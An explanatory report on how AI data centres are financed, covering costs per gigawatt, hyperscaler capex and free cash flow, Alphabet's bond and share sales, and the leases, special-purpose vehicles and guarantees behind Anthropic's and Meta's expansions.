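# How capital markets fund AI data centres, and how far the spending can grow

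## What is being built, and the financial terms needed

An AI data centre is a group of buildings full of computers that train AI models and run them for users. The largest cost tens of billions of dollars each, and companies are building many at once. Until recently the biggest cloud and internet companies could pay for this out of their own earnings, but that is ending. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), a paper for the Brookings Institution, cites projections that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle will together invest more than $800 billion in 2026, more than the cash their operations bring in.

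A growing share of the money therefore comes from outsiders such as banks, bond buyers, private lenders and infrastructure funds. They hope to be repaid, over five or fifteen or more years, out of what people and businesses pay for AI. Which of this spending do its backers expect to repay its cost, on what evidence, and who pays if it does not? In January 2026 the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, judged the risks to the financial system to be moderate. But its bulletin, *Financing the AI boom* (2026), also concluded that the boom can last only if AI firms meet high earnings expectations.

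### The parts of a data centre

The computers sit in racks, metal cabinets a little over two metres tall. A common rack from the chip designer Nvidia holds 72 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the calculation in AI. It draws more than 100 kilowatts, enough for about 100 American homes, while a rack in an ordinary data centre draws about 10 kilowatts, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an explainer from the research group Epoch AI. Switches and cables join the racks into a network so that thousands of chips can work on one AI model.

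Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, and fans cannot remove it fast enough. A liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes its heat to water, which releases it outdoors through large chillers or cooling towers. The racks are also heavy, and Fortune (2026) describes them standing on concrete slabs rather than the raised floors used in older cloud data centres.

Power comes from the public grid, from gas turbines on the site, or from both, with diesel generators as backup. Getting it is often the slowest part of building a data centre. A grid connection in a crowded hub such as London can take up to a decade, according to Reuters' *How Big Tech’s $630b AI splurge will fall short*. A company that buys $10 billion of chips but cannot get the electrical transformers to power them owns equipment that loses value and earns nothing. Land accounts for at most about 6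 percent of the budget, even though the sites are huge. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, covers 875 acres.

### What one gigawatt costs

Builders describe a data centre by its electrical capacity, because power limits how many chips it can run. One gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts (MW), is roughly the average electricity use of Seattle.

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates about $41 billion for a 1 GW AI campus. The figure scales up from a 200 MW example that costs $8.2 billion: $2.2 billion for the facility, $0.4 billion for extra power infrastructure such as substations, and $5.6 billion for computing equipment. The research firm Bernstein arrived at a similar total on 5 October 2026 by pricing the components one by one. Its range, as 东方财富网's *海外研选* (2026) reported on a Chinese financial news site, runs from $34.6 billion to $39.5 billion depending on the chips. The top of the range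 is for Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, and divides like this:

| Part of a 1 GW data centre | Cost | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Computing racks, including their networking | $26.8 billion | 68% |
| Land and buildings | $4.5 billion | 11% |
| Power equipment | $3.2 billion | 8% |
| Cooling | $1.8 billion | 5% |
| Other mechanical and electrical equipment | $3.2 billion | 8% |

Cheaper chips do not make for a much cheaper data centre. One of Google's own systems costs about $2.7 million and a Rubin rack about $7.5 million, but the Google system also draws much less power, so a gigawatt has room for almost three times as many. The hardware bill per gigawatt comes out nearly the same. (The amount of useful computing may not, and Bernstein's comparison leaves that aside.)

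These totals are all uncertain. Bernstein's figure for a Rubin data centre was about $47 billion in June, according to 卜, in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*, an article on another Chinese financial site. By October the analysts had lowered their assumptions about memory prices and the storage in each rack, and had excluded some external storage. Estimates also differ in what they count towards a gigawatt. Some include only the power that reaches the computers, while others include everything the site draws, such as power for cooling. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put the typical cost per gigawatt at $44 billion on the first measure and nearer $30 billion on the second, which Van Nieuwerburgh and Bernstein both use. A fair working figure for 2026 is about $40 billion per gigawatt, two-thirds of it for computing equipment.

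### Why the parts age at different speeds

A chip usually loses its value long before it breaks. Bernstein's June figures show a Rubin rack doing 3.5 times as many calculations per second as a rack from the previous generation, Blackwell. The Rubin rack draws about 220 kilowatts, compared with the 142 that Van Nieuwerburgh gives for a recent Blackwell rack, so it does much more computing per unit of electricity. An owner with a fixed power connection therefore has to decide whether to keep running old racks or use that power for new ones. Companies mostly depreciate servers over four to six years, but it is disputed whether AI chips stay worth running that long.

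Buildings, transformers and cooling plant last much longer, and land does not wear out. Epoch AI converts these lifespans into yearly costs in its model of a 1 GW data centre. Each dollar spent on servers and networking costs 24 cents a year, which covers gradual replacement and a return to investors or lenders. Each dollar spent on buildings costs 13 cents a year. At those rates, the racks in Bernstein's breakdown account for about four-fifths of the yearly cost of the equipment and buildings, but only two-thirds of the purchase price.

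A building can become outdated too. The power drawn by a rack has risen from 5 or 10 kilowatts to well over 100, and Van Nieuwerburgh notes that many existing data centres cannot take the new racks without extensive refitting. A building that lasts for decades may therefore not suit the chips of 2032. A cautious lender will want loans against chips repaid within a few years, and can allow longer for a building, though perhaps not as long as for an office block.

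### Who pays whom

Lenders and shareholders provide the money. They include banks, insurers, pension funds and private credit funds, the last of which lend their investors' money directly to companies. The money goes to the owner of the building and the owner of the chips, which may be different companies. A cloud provider owns or rents both and sells computing capacity. The largest cloud and internet companies are called hyperscalers. They are Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and, in many counts, Oracle, though Meta uses most of its capacity itself. Neoclouds are younger companies, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, whose main business is renting out AI computing. Cloud providers' customers include AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train models and sell access to them. The final customer is the person or business that pays to use the AI.

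In an invented example, five companies and any lenders to them have a stake in a 100 MW data centre that costs $4 billion. Marsh Lane Property spends $1.3 billion on the land, the building, the power equipment and the cooling. Tern Equipment spends $2.7 billion on racks. Corvid Cloud rents the building for fifteen years at $150 million a year and the racks for five years at $700 million a year, and spends another $100 million a year on electricity and staff. It sells all the capacity to an AI developer, Pell AI, for $1.1 billion a year and keeps the $150 million difference. Pell AI sells access to its models to thousands of businesses, including Harrow Mutual, which uses them to sort insurance claims.

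Once the site is running, payments flow the other way, from Harrow Mutual towards the lenders. If too few customers sign up, Pell AI may stop paying Corvid, which still owes $850 million a year in rent. If Corvid then fails, Marsh Lane is left with an empty building that another tenant might want. Tern's position is worse, since its racks lose value every month they stand idle. The losses stop spreading only if a company in the chain can pay out of other income, as Meta can from advertising, or if someone has promised to cover the payments.

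Real arrangements look much like this. At Lake Mariner, one of the sites that will house computers for Anthropic, the developer TeraWulf is responsible for completing the buildings, which its project companies own. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how a cloud company, Fluidstack, rents them for an initial ten years and supplies the space to Anthropic. A separate company buys the racks for Anthropic's expansion and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Google has promised to cover some of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying rent. By contrast, a hyperscaler that builds with its own cash and runs its own AI service fills nearly every role itself.

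### The financial terms

Debt is money that a company must repay with interest. Equity is money from shareholders, who own the company and get whatever remains after everyone else is paid. Suppose Marsh Lane raised its $1.3 billion as $1 billion of debt and $300 million of equity. If it fails and the building sells for $1.1 billion, the lenders recover everything and the shareholders get $100 million. If the building sells for $900 million, the lenders lose $100 million and the shareholders get nothing.

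That mix is fairly typical. In the March 2026 draft of the same paper, Van Nieuwerburgh expected debt to cover 70 to 80 percent of the cost of buildings and power infrastructure in many projects. Lenders receive no more than the agreed interest, however well AI does, while shareholders keep the gains. The two groups can therefore price the same boom differently. In January, the BIS bulletin found that share prices had run far ahead of prices in the debt markets.

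Secured debt gives the lender a claim on particular assets, called collateral, that it can seize and sell if the company doesn't pay. Unsecured lenders rely only on the company's general ability to pay. If a company owes $100 million of each kind and fails with $20 million in the bank and a $100 million building pledged as collateral, the secured lenders get the building's full value and the unsecured lenders share the $20 million.

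Rating agencies such as Moody's and S&P grade borrowers and their debts by the risk of default. Investment grade covers the safer ratings, from AAA down to BBB− on S&P's scale. Anything lower is high yield, or "junk", and its borrowers pay more interest, perhaps 8 percent when an investment-grade company pays 5.5 percent. All five hyperscalers were investment grade when Van Nieuwerburgh wrote in March, while OpenAI and Anthropic had no public credit rating. This difference is a large part of why lenders care so much about which company signs the lease.

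The spread is the extra interest a borrower pays above government bonds of the same maturity. If the government pays 4 percent to borrow for ten years and a company pays 5.5 percent, the company's spread is 1.5 percentage points, or 150 basis points. On a $1 billion loan, every extra percentage point costs $10 million a year.

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. Some published totals also include finance leases, which are long rentals that accounting rules treat much like purchases, so two capex figures for the same company can differ by billions. Operating cash flow is the cash a business generates before it pays for investment. Free cash flow is what remains after subtracting capex paid in cash. A company with $10 billion of operating cash flow and $7 billion of capex has $3 billion of free cash flow. If capex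 rises to $12 billion, free cash flow falls to minus $2 billion, and the company must borrow the shortfall, raise it from shareholders or take it out of savings.

Depreciation spreads the cost of an asset over its useful life, the number of years the owner expects it to earn money. Tern's $2.7 billion of racks add $450 million a year to its expenses if depreciated over six years, or $900 million a year over three. Tern paid the cash at the start, but its accounts spread the expense over later years. This difference in timing means a company can report a healthy profit while its free cash flow is deeply negative. If everything in Bernstein's $39.5 billion data centre is written off over six years, depreciation is $6.6 billion a year, about five times the annual electricity bill of $1.3 billion.

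The cost of capital is the yearly return that lenders and shareholders together require. If Marsh Lane's lenders want 7 percent on their $1 billion and its shareholders want 12 percent on their $300 million, the building has to earn $106 million a year after running expenses and depreciation, ignoring tax, or about 8.2 percent of its cost. If it earned 6 percent, it would still cover the interest, but the remaining $8 million would be a return of less than 3 percent for the shareholders, who would have earned more from government bonds.

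## How the largest cloud companies use cash, bonds and shares

Hyperscalers pay for data centres first out of operating cash flow, which carries no interest and needs no agreement from outside investors. If that runs short, they can spend their savings or cut share buybacks, in which a company uses spare cash to buy its own shares from investors. Next, they usually issue bonds, which are loans that investors can trade. They issue new shares last, because managers who expect AI to be profitable would rather borrow than share the gains with new shareholders.

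Alphabet, Google's parent company, has used nearly all of these sources since 2025, and not in strict order. It spent $28.3 billion on buybacks in the first half of 2025 and nothing in the first half of 2026. Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly filing with the US securities regulator, accounts for about $189 billion that came in and went out between January and June 2026:

| Money in | Amount | Money out | Amount |
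|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | $84.9 billion | Cash capex | $80.6 billion |
| New debt, minus repayments | $51.0 billion | Acquisitions and intangible assets | $33.7 billion |
| New shares, including convertible ones | $49.6 billion | Non-marketable securities, such as stakes in private companies, minus sales | $20.4 billion |
| Sale of stakes in subsidiaries | $3.8 billion | Payments linked to employees' shares | $12.1 billion |
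| | | Dividends | $5.2 billion |
| | | Additions to cash and marketable securities | $35.0 billion |
| | | Other | $2.2 billion |

Alphabet's operating cash still exceeded its capex by $4.3 billion over those six months, but the company also raised about $100 billion from new debt and shares. Part of that paid for acquisitions, mainly the security company Wiz, and part went into reserves, so not all of a hyperscaler's borrowing should be counted as money for data centres. Without the new debt and shares, though, Alphabet would have had to draw about $66 billion from its reserves to pay for everything else in the table.

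Those savings grew from $126.8 billion to $242.5 billion, though Alphabet added only $35 billion. Most of the other $80 billion probably comes from gains on shares it already owned, since it recorded very large gains on its stake in SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company. Such holdings are a weaker reserve than cash because they could lose much of their value in the same market fall that made it hard to borrow.

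### When capex overtakes operating cash

In June 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the combined cash capex of five hyperscalers (Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) would overtake their operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026 if recent trends continued. They would then no longer be able to pay for their capex out of operating cash alone. Epoch AI fitted a constant growth rate to each total, using quarterly figures from company filings for the second quarter of 2023, just after the release of GPT-4, to the first quarter of 2026. Cash capex had grown by about 70 percent a year and operating cash flow by about 23 percent.

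Capex grows 70 percent a year and operating cash flow 23 percent, so the share of operating cash that goes into capex is multiplied by about 1.38 each year (1.70 ÷ 1.23). At these rates, a company that spends 50 percent of its operating cash on capex will spend 69 percent a year later and 96 percent after two years. About two months after that, its capex will exceed its operating cash flow.

The companies' dates differ because they started from different positions. At about the time of the analysis, Oracle had already crossed and Amazon was crossing. If the same trends continued, Alphabet would cross around the first quarter of 2027, Meta around the third quarter of 2027 and Microsoft around the third quarter of 2028.

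The combined crossover date stayed between the second and fourth quarters of 2026 when Epoch AI started the operating cash series at different points between early 2022 and mid-2023. Amazon takes in much of its cash around Christmas, and adjusting for the seasons delayed the crossover by about a quarter. A bigger uncertainty is whether the growth rates will last. New data centres should bring in new revenue, which could speed up the growth of operating cash. Epoch AI did not model this, and it presented the dates as extrapolations, not forecasts.

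### The third-quarter results

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counted more than $210 billion of capex at Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta for July to September 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Their combined free cash flow over the previous twelve months was about $62 billion, down from $209 billion. These totals exclude Oracle.

| Company | Capex, Q3 2026 | Guidance for 2026 | Epoch AI's crossover date | Free cash flow |
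|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $220 billion | About mid-2026 | Negative in Q3; −$42.4 billion over twelve months |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion | Q1 2027 | −$9.1 billion in Q3; +$19.7 billion over twelve months |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion | Q3 2027 | −$2.1 billion in Q3 |
| Microsoft | About $45 billion | $170 billion | Q3 2028 | Positive in Q3 |
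| Total | Over $210 billion | $720–740 billion | | +$62 billion over twelve months |

The companies' own accounts support the main figures. Amazon (2026) reported operating cash flow of $168.3 billion for the twelve months to September, but a free cash outflow of $42.4 billion. In the twelve months to March, its free cash flow was still positive, at $1.2 billion. Alphabet's operations brought in $42.3 billion in the third quarter, but it spent $51.4 billion in cash on capex, leaving free cash flow of negative $9.1 billion (Rijo, 2026). Meta's free cash flow also turned negative, from $10.6 billion a year earlier (Xinhua, 2026).

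Epoch AI's combined date looks about right. The $62 billion is positive, but it covers a whole year, including quarters when spending was much lower. A quarter earlier, the twelve-month total was about $151 billion. The third quarter of 2026 then replaced the third quarter of 2025 in the sum, so it must have been $88 billion worse. Quarters in the year to September 2025 averaged only $52 billion, so in the third quarter of 2026 the four companies together probably spent tens of billions of dollars more than their operations generated. Including Oracle would probably make the shortfall larger.

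The projected dates for individual companies were less accurate. Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative in the second quarter of 2026, three quarters earlier than projected, and Meta's turned negative a year early. Some of the decline is temporary. In July Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European antitrust fine and interest on it, and over the quarter it put $3.2 billion into inventory. Without those two items, its free cash flow would have been close to zero. Meta recorded a $9.9 billion charge for a legal settlement, and any part it paid in the quarter would also have reduced its cash.

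However, capital spending also grew faster than the 70 percent trend, by 114 percent at Alphabet and 80 percent at Meta. Alphabet's guidance implies it will spend $63–73 billion in the last three months of the year. To cover this from operating cash, it would need to generate 50 to 70 percent more than it did in the third quarter.

The capex figures are not strictly comparable. Amazon's $78.7 billion includes finance leases, but its $220 billion guidance is for cash capex. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, Associated Press, 2026) reports that the guidance also covers robots, semiconductors and satellites. When Amazon calculates free cash flow, it first subtracts incentives and the proceeds of asset sales from its purchases. Meta's figure includes the principal it repays on finance leases. Microsoft cut its guidance by $5 billion because capacity from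 other companies was delayed, which suggests that its figure includes some leased equipment.

If a company takes $10 billion of servers on a five-year finance lease, a measure that counts new leases adds $10 billion at once. Meta's method adds roughly $2 billion a year as the company repays the principal, and a measure of purchases alone adds nothing. The purchases-only measure is useful for free cash flow because it counts cash when it leaves the company, but it omits much of the growth in computing capacity.

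Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* adds new finance leases to cash purchases, using standard entries in the filings of all five hyperscalers. On that measure, the trend pointed to $770 billion in 2026. Company statements and analysts' projections at the time implied slower growth. By October, combined guidance from the other four companies had reached $720–740 billion, so Oracle would need to add only $30–50 billion for the total to match the trend. Allowing for the mixed definitions, spending has not slowed in the way those projections implied.

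### How profit can rise while cash runs short

Alphabet's operating income, its profit before interest, tax and investment gains, rose by 30 percent in the third quarter to $40.6 billion. In the same three months, its free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion. Most of the difference arises because Alphabet paid $51.4 billion for property and equipment but charged only $8.4 billion of depreciation against its profit.

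The rest of the expense will come later, as depreciation. Alphabet's finance chief told investors that about 65 percent of the quarter's spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which the company generally depreciates over six years. The remainder went on data centres, which have useful lives of seven to 40 years. If the whole $51.4 billion splits the same way, and the buildings last 25 years on average, one quarter's purchases will add about $6.3 billion a year to depreciation. A full year of spending at that pace would add $25 billion a year, equal to about 15 percent of Alphabet's current operating income. Profits will fall unless revenue grows enough to cover the added depreciation.

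Companies start depreciating equipment only when it is ready for use. At the end of June, Alphabet owned $122.8 billion of assets that were not yet in service, up from $78.6 billion six months earlier. It had paid for most of them, but they had not yet reduced its profit.

Cash and profit can also differ for reasons unrelated to capex. Alphabet sells complete systems built around TPUs, its own AI chips. Until it sells a system, it records the cost as inventory, so the spending reduces cash but not profit. Its inventory grew from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Customers also owed it more money for sales it had already counted as revenue. Partly for these reasons, operating cash flow fell by 13 percent in the third quarter, although it rose by 13 percent over the nine months.

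Net income, the final profit figure, can be even more misleading because it includes changes in the value of investments. In the second quarter, Amazon reported net income of $62.6 billion, including $53.4 billion of other pre-tax income, mostly from its stake in Anthropic. Alphabet reported $112.2 billion, including $99.0 billion of pre-tax gains on shares. Neither company can use these gains to pay for construction unless it sells the shares or borrows against them. The next quarter, Alphabet's shareholdings lost value and its net income fell by 24 percent, although its main businesses did better, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

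Operating income is a better guide to whether the existing businesses can support the spending. Amazon's rose from $17.4 billion to $28.1 billion in the third quarter, with its highest operating margin ever. Meta (2026) reported a 37 percent fall, but without the legal settlement its operating income would have risen about 11 percent. Negative free cash flow at these companies therefore comes mainly from a decision to build rather than from failing businesses. Managers can in principle reverse that decision, but not quickly. Alphabet, for example, had committed to $924 billion of future purchases by the end of September.

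### Bonds that the whole company repays

The Bank of England estimates that the largest cloud companies will sell more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025 (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). That is about 8 percent of all bond issuance by investment-grade companies. Together with chipmakers and data-centre operators, they are borrowing more than the governments of some large advanced economies, including Britain.

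Alphabet is one of the largest borrowers. It sold $20.0 billion of dollar bonds in the first half of the year and $31.8 billion in sterling, Swiss francs, euros, Canadian dollars and yen. It sold another $28.7 billion in the third quarter. Borrowing in several currencies lets it reach insurers and pension funds that would rather not hold dollar debt.

These bonds are unsecured, and Alphabet must repay them even if the data centre it builds with the money earns nothing. It can repay them from search advertising, YouTube, cloud services or anything else it owns. Bondholders lose money only if the company cannot pay, or if they sell the bonds early for less than they paid. That makes these bonds much safer than a loan that depends on one building and one tenant.

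Alphabet can also borrow for very long periods. Its bonds fall due between 2028 and 2126, and the last of them pays 6.125 percent a year. If Alphabet replaces its servers every six years, it will go through more than 16 generations of them before it has to repay that bond, so the buyer is relying on Alphabet to find some profitable business for a century.

Someone who buys that bond at face value gets almost all of its value from the yearly interest. At an interest rate of 6.125 percent, the right to receive $1,000 in a hundred years is worth less than $3 today. The bond's price therefore depends heavily on market rates. If rates on similar bonds rose by one percentage point, the century bond would lose about 14 percent of its value, while a three-year bond would lose less than 3 percent. Alphabet, meanwhile, has fixed its interest cost for a hundred years and does not have to find new lenders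 in a bad market.

So far Alphabet can easily afford its borrowing. Its interest expense in the second quarter was $1.3 billion, five times as much as a year earlier but only about 3 percent of its operating income. Its long-term debt more than doubled in six months, from $46.5 billion to $98.2 billion, but was still less than half its cash and marketable securities.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) concluded that AI investment may be helping to push up real interest rates (rates after inflation) around the world, which would make borrowing more expensive for governments and households too. The Bank expects AI companies to need more outside money in 2027, including from the stock market.

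### Alphabet's share sale

In June 2026 Alphabet raised $49.5 billion after fees by selling shares. The public bought $20.5 billion of ordinary shares, and an affiliate of Berkshire Hathaway, the American investment group, bought another $10.0 billion. The remaining $19.0 billion came from mandatory convertible preferred stock, which pays a fixed dividend for about three years and then turns into ordinary shares.

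Alphabet said in its filing that it would use the money for "general corporate purposes, including capital expenditures to scale AI infrastructure and global compute". This confirms that AI data centres were one reason for the sale, but Alphabet could spend all of the money on something else.

The ordinary shares were cheap for Alphabet to issue. It sold about 86 million of them, roughly 0.7 percent of its total, for around $350 each. At the current annual dividend of 88 cents a share, they will cost it about $76 million a year. They will cost more than that only if the AI spending succeeds, because the buyers will then own a small part of the gains.

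The preferred stock is more expensive. It pays 6.25 percent, or about $1.2 billion a year, which Alphabet may pay in cash or shares. Around May 2029, each $1,000 of the Class A version will convert into between 2.252 and 2.816 ordinary Class A shares, depending on their price. An investor will get the maximum number, worth $704, if the price has fallen to $250, and the minimum, worth about $1,351, if it has risen to $600. Investors bear the full loss below about $355 a share and, in return for the dividend, give up any gain between $355 and $444. Alphabet never has to repay the $1,000 in cash.

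Alphabet also arranged to sell up to $40 billion of ordinary shares gradually on the stock market. It intends to use the money mainly to pay the taxes due when employees receive shares as part of their pay. It had sold none by the end of June, but it sold $12.4 billion of stock in the third quarter, probably under this arrangement. Although the stated purpose is unrelated to AI, paying the taxes this way leaves Alphabet with more cash that it could spend on data centres.

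Alphabet's reasons for selling shares are less obvious, given its $242 billion in cash and securities. One likely reason was to keep its debt in proportion to its equity. Shareholders take losses before lenders do, so selling shares makes it easier to keep borrowing at low rates. Alphabet may also have wanted to raise the money while its share price was high. It spent $28.3 billion buying back shares in the first half of 2025, then raised $49.6 billion from shareholders in the first half of 2026. That swing of $78 billion is nearly as large as its capex for the half-year.

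Meta may also sell new shares, though it has not announced a sale. It plans to create a class of non-voting shares in January 2027, which it could use for investment, acquisitions or employees' pay. Issuing these shares would not weaken the control of its existing voting shareholders.

### Microsoft and Oracle

Microsoft is the hyperscaler most able to keep funding itself. Of Fitzgerald's four, only Microsoft had positive free cash flow in the third quarter. Subtracting Amazon's and Alphabet's figures from the combined total leaves about $85 billion over twelve months for Microsoft and Meta together, and Meta's latest quarter added nothing to that. Epoch AI's date of 2028 for Microsoft may be too late, as the same method's dates for Alphabet and Meta were. Even so, Microsoft could stop selling bonds for a while and keep building.

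Oracle has the least room to increase its spending. Its capex already exceeded its operating cash flow when Epoch AI did its analysis, so it needs savings or outside money even to maintain its current spending. Like the other four companies, it was still investment grade in March 2026. Losing that status would matter more to Oracle than to Microsoft, because many insurers and bond funds limit how much high-yield debt they hold, and Oracle cannot simply wait for a better market. If a company borrows $30 billion a year and its interest rate rises by one percentage point, it pays an extra $300 million in the first year and $900 million in the third, as the loans accumulate. If borrowing costs keep rising, leasing a data centre eventually becomes cheaper than borrowing to build one.

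## Leases, special-purpose companies and guarantees

A company can get a data centre without borrowing by signing a long lease, while another company borrows against the rent. Large cloud companies lease to spread out their costs, and young AI developers lease because few lenders would give them tens of billions of dollars directly. Even with a lease, lenders may want a backstop, a promise by a financially stronger company to cover some payments if the tenant fails to make them.

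Anthropic's expansion depends on leases and backstops. By August 2026, Epoch AI had identified nearly $50 billion of debt that other companies had raised for the expansion: $34.5 billion for chips and $15.2 billion for buildings.

### The chips

The $34.5 billion pays for more than 1 GW of computing racks built around Google's TPU chips, which Broadcom helps to design and supply. The borrower is a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), a company created for one transaction, which owns the racks and owes the debt. A unit of the investment firm Apollo formed it and raised some equity as well, according to The Paypers' *Apollo and Blackstone close USD 35 billion chip financing deal for Anthropic*. The financing has four steps:

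1. Anthropic commits to lease the racks for five years.
2. Investors agree to lend to the SPV. They rely on Anthropic's rent for repayment and can claim the racks if the rent stops.
3. As the racks arrive, the investors release the money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, and the SPV buys the racks with it.
4. Anthropic pays rent to the SPV, which uses it to pay interest and repay the debt.

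Releasing the money in stages keeps the debt roughly in line with the collateral. The stages average about $2.2 billion each. If Anthropic failed after four stages, the investors would have lent about $8.6 billion and could claim racks that had recently cost about that much.

Anthropic pays rent over time instead of finding $34.5 billion at once, but the rent is still large. Repaying the whole debt in five equal yearly payments, at an average interest rate of about 6 percent, would take roughly $8.2 billion a year. Anthropic's annualised revenue (its latest sales scaled up to a full year) was only about $9 billion at the end of 2025 but had passed $47 billion by May 2026, which makes the rent look much more affordable.

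The investors hold three classes of debt:

| Class | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's backstop | Order of repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6.0 billion | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | Yes | Before B |
| A2 | $24.0 billion | 5.75% | Yes | Before B |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No | Last |

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. Suppose Broadcom chooses a sale when the SPV owes $20 billion on A1 and A2 and $3 billion on B. If the racks sell for $8 billion, the A1 and A2 investors get all of it, Broadcom pays them the other $12 billion, and the B investors get nothing. If the racks sell for $21 billion, Broadcom pays nothing and the B investors recover $1 billion. Broadcom would probably prefer to take over the lease if it could find another customer for the racks.

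Broadcom wrote in its filing that the backstop supports the customer's lease obligations, and that Broadcom's exposure rises as racks arrive and falls as the customer pays, with a maximum of $29 billion. Press accounts are less reliable than the filing and differ from one another. The Paypers reported that Broadcom would cover interest payments, while Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, written before the deal closed, described support for the resale value of the racks.

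Broadcom could probably afford that. Its operations generated $10.5 billion in cash in the three months to early May, so the maximum equals a little over eight months of operating cash flow at that rate. But if Anthropic failed, Broadcom would lose a chip customer just as it had to pay out on the guarantee. Its five largest end customers account for about 45 percent of its revenue.

### What the backstop is worth

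The B investors receive 2.75 percentage points more interest than the A2 investors, which comes to $660 million a year on $24 billion. Broadcom's backstop explains only part of the difference, because the A2 investors also get paid first when the racks are sold. Epoch AI therefore treats 2.75 points as an upper bound on the backstop's value to investors.

If investors would have accepted 7 percent for debt with the first claim on the racks but no backstop, the first claim would be worth 1.5 percentage points and the backstop 1.25 points, or $300 million a year. Nobody can observe the real split, because the SPV sold no debt of that kind.

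The upper bound also concerns only the interest rate. Investors were willing to lend $4.5 billion at 8.5 percent without Broadcom's support, but they might not have lent $34.5 billion on those terms. If so, the backstop helped Anthropic mainly by making the deal much larger, a benefit that comparing interest rates cannot measure.

### The buildings

Most of these racks need buildings, which Anthropic does not own either. At Lake Mariner and four other sites, project companies have borrowed to build data centres that Anthropic will use through Fluidstack.

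| Site | Developer | Power for computers | Debt | Debt per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.2 billion | $8.5 million |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.7 billion | $8.4 million |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.3 billion | $7.7 million |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.3 billion | $13.3 million |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 MW | $5.7 billion | $13.3 million |
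| Total | | 1,428 MW | $15.2 billion | $10.6 million |

River Bend and Meridian Arc have borrowed over 50% more per megawatt than the other sites. Either they cost more to build or their lenders have accepted a smaller share of equity in the funding.

During construction, Lake Mariner's lenders rely on TeraWulf to fund and complete the buildings. They then depend on rent from Fluidstack, which starts as each building is finished. Fluidstack has a ten-year lease that it can extend twice, by five years each time. If Fluidstack defaults, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or it can fund a termination payment that goes towards the debt. The lenders can also claim the buildings.

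Google's backstop for each building takes effect only when that building's lease begins, so it does not protect lenders if TeraWulf never finishes the building. That gap and the limits on Google's support probably help explain why the debt pays 7.75 percent, two points more than A2, even though a building lasts much longer than a chip. Lake Mariner has no comparable debt without the backstop, so its interest rate does not show how much the backstop saved. At 7.75 percent, interest on the full $3.2 billion is $248 million a year.

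The chip deal and the building deals have separate lenders, but both depend on Anthropic's payments. If these stopped, the SPV would lose its rent and Fluidstack would lose its main source of money for the rent at all five sites. Broadcom and Google might then both have to pay. They would have a reason to cooperate, since the racks and the powered buildings are worth more together than apart.

### Meta's part-owned campuses

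Meta is a much stronger borrower than Anthropic, but it also uses outside money. According to Fitzgerald, it owns 20 percent of data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas and has committed to pay that share of their expected $41 billion cost, or $8.2 billion, leaving $32.8 billion for others to provide. Meta will rent the Texas campus from 2028 and the Louisiana campus from 2029.

The other $32.8 billion is nearly as much as all of Meta's capex in the third quarter of 2026, but Meta does not spend it, so its capex excludes it. Capex alone therefore understates how much construction each hyperscaler has caused.

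In Louisiana, Meta has also given a residual value guarantee, a promise to compensate investors if the buildings lose value. It would matter if Meta left before its rent had repaid them. For example, if a tenant guarantees that a campus will be worth at least $20 billion when it leaves, and the campus is then worth $14 billion, the tenant pays the $6 billion difference. It pays nothing if the campus is worth $20 billion or more. The guarantee gives investors some protection against being left with an empty or outdated building, so they can accept a lease shorter than their loan.

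Meta's guarantee is capped at $28 billion, according to company filings cited in *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Outside investors are contributing about $32.8 billion to both campuses combined, so the cap equals at least 85 percent of their contribution to the Louisiana campus. In practice, Meta has kept much of the risk that the campus loses its value, although other companies have provided most of the money to build it.

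Meta has recorded no liability for this guarantee because it considers a payment "not probable". That judgement may be fair, but someone who reads only Meta's balance sheet will not see the guarantee, which could cost the company $28 billion.

### When a commitment reaches the balance sheet

A balance sheet lists what a company owns and owes on one date. American accounting rules add the promises in these deals to it at different times:

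| Promise | When it appears |
|---|---|
| Lease that has not begun | It does not appear, though the notes to the accounts disclose large ones |
| Lease of more than a year that has begun | The tenant records the value of the remaining fixed payments as a liability, with a matching asset |
| Purchase commitment | The buyer normally records a liability when the goods or services arrive |
| Guarantee of another company's payments | The guarantor usually records a small estimated value at the start, and more if a loss becomes probable |
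| Debt of an SPV | A company adds it to its own debt if it controls the SPV's main activities and shares significantly in its losses or gains |

In the invented example, Corvid Cloud leases a building from Marsh Lane Property for $150 million a year for fifteen years, a total of $2.25 billion. Corvid's balance sheet shows no liability until the lease begins and Corvid can use the building. The liability is then about $1.46 billion rather than the full amount, because accountants discount later payments (here at 6 percent a year). Some measures of Corvid's debt will still leave this liability out, because companies report many leases separately from loans and bonds.

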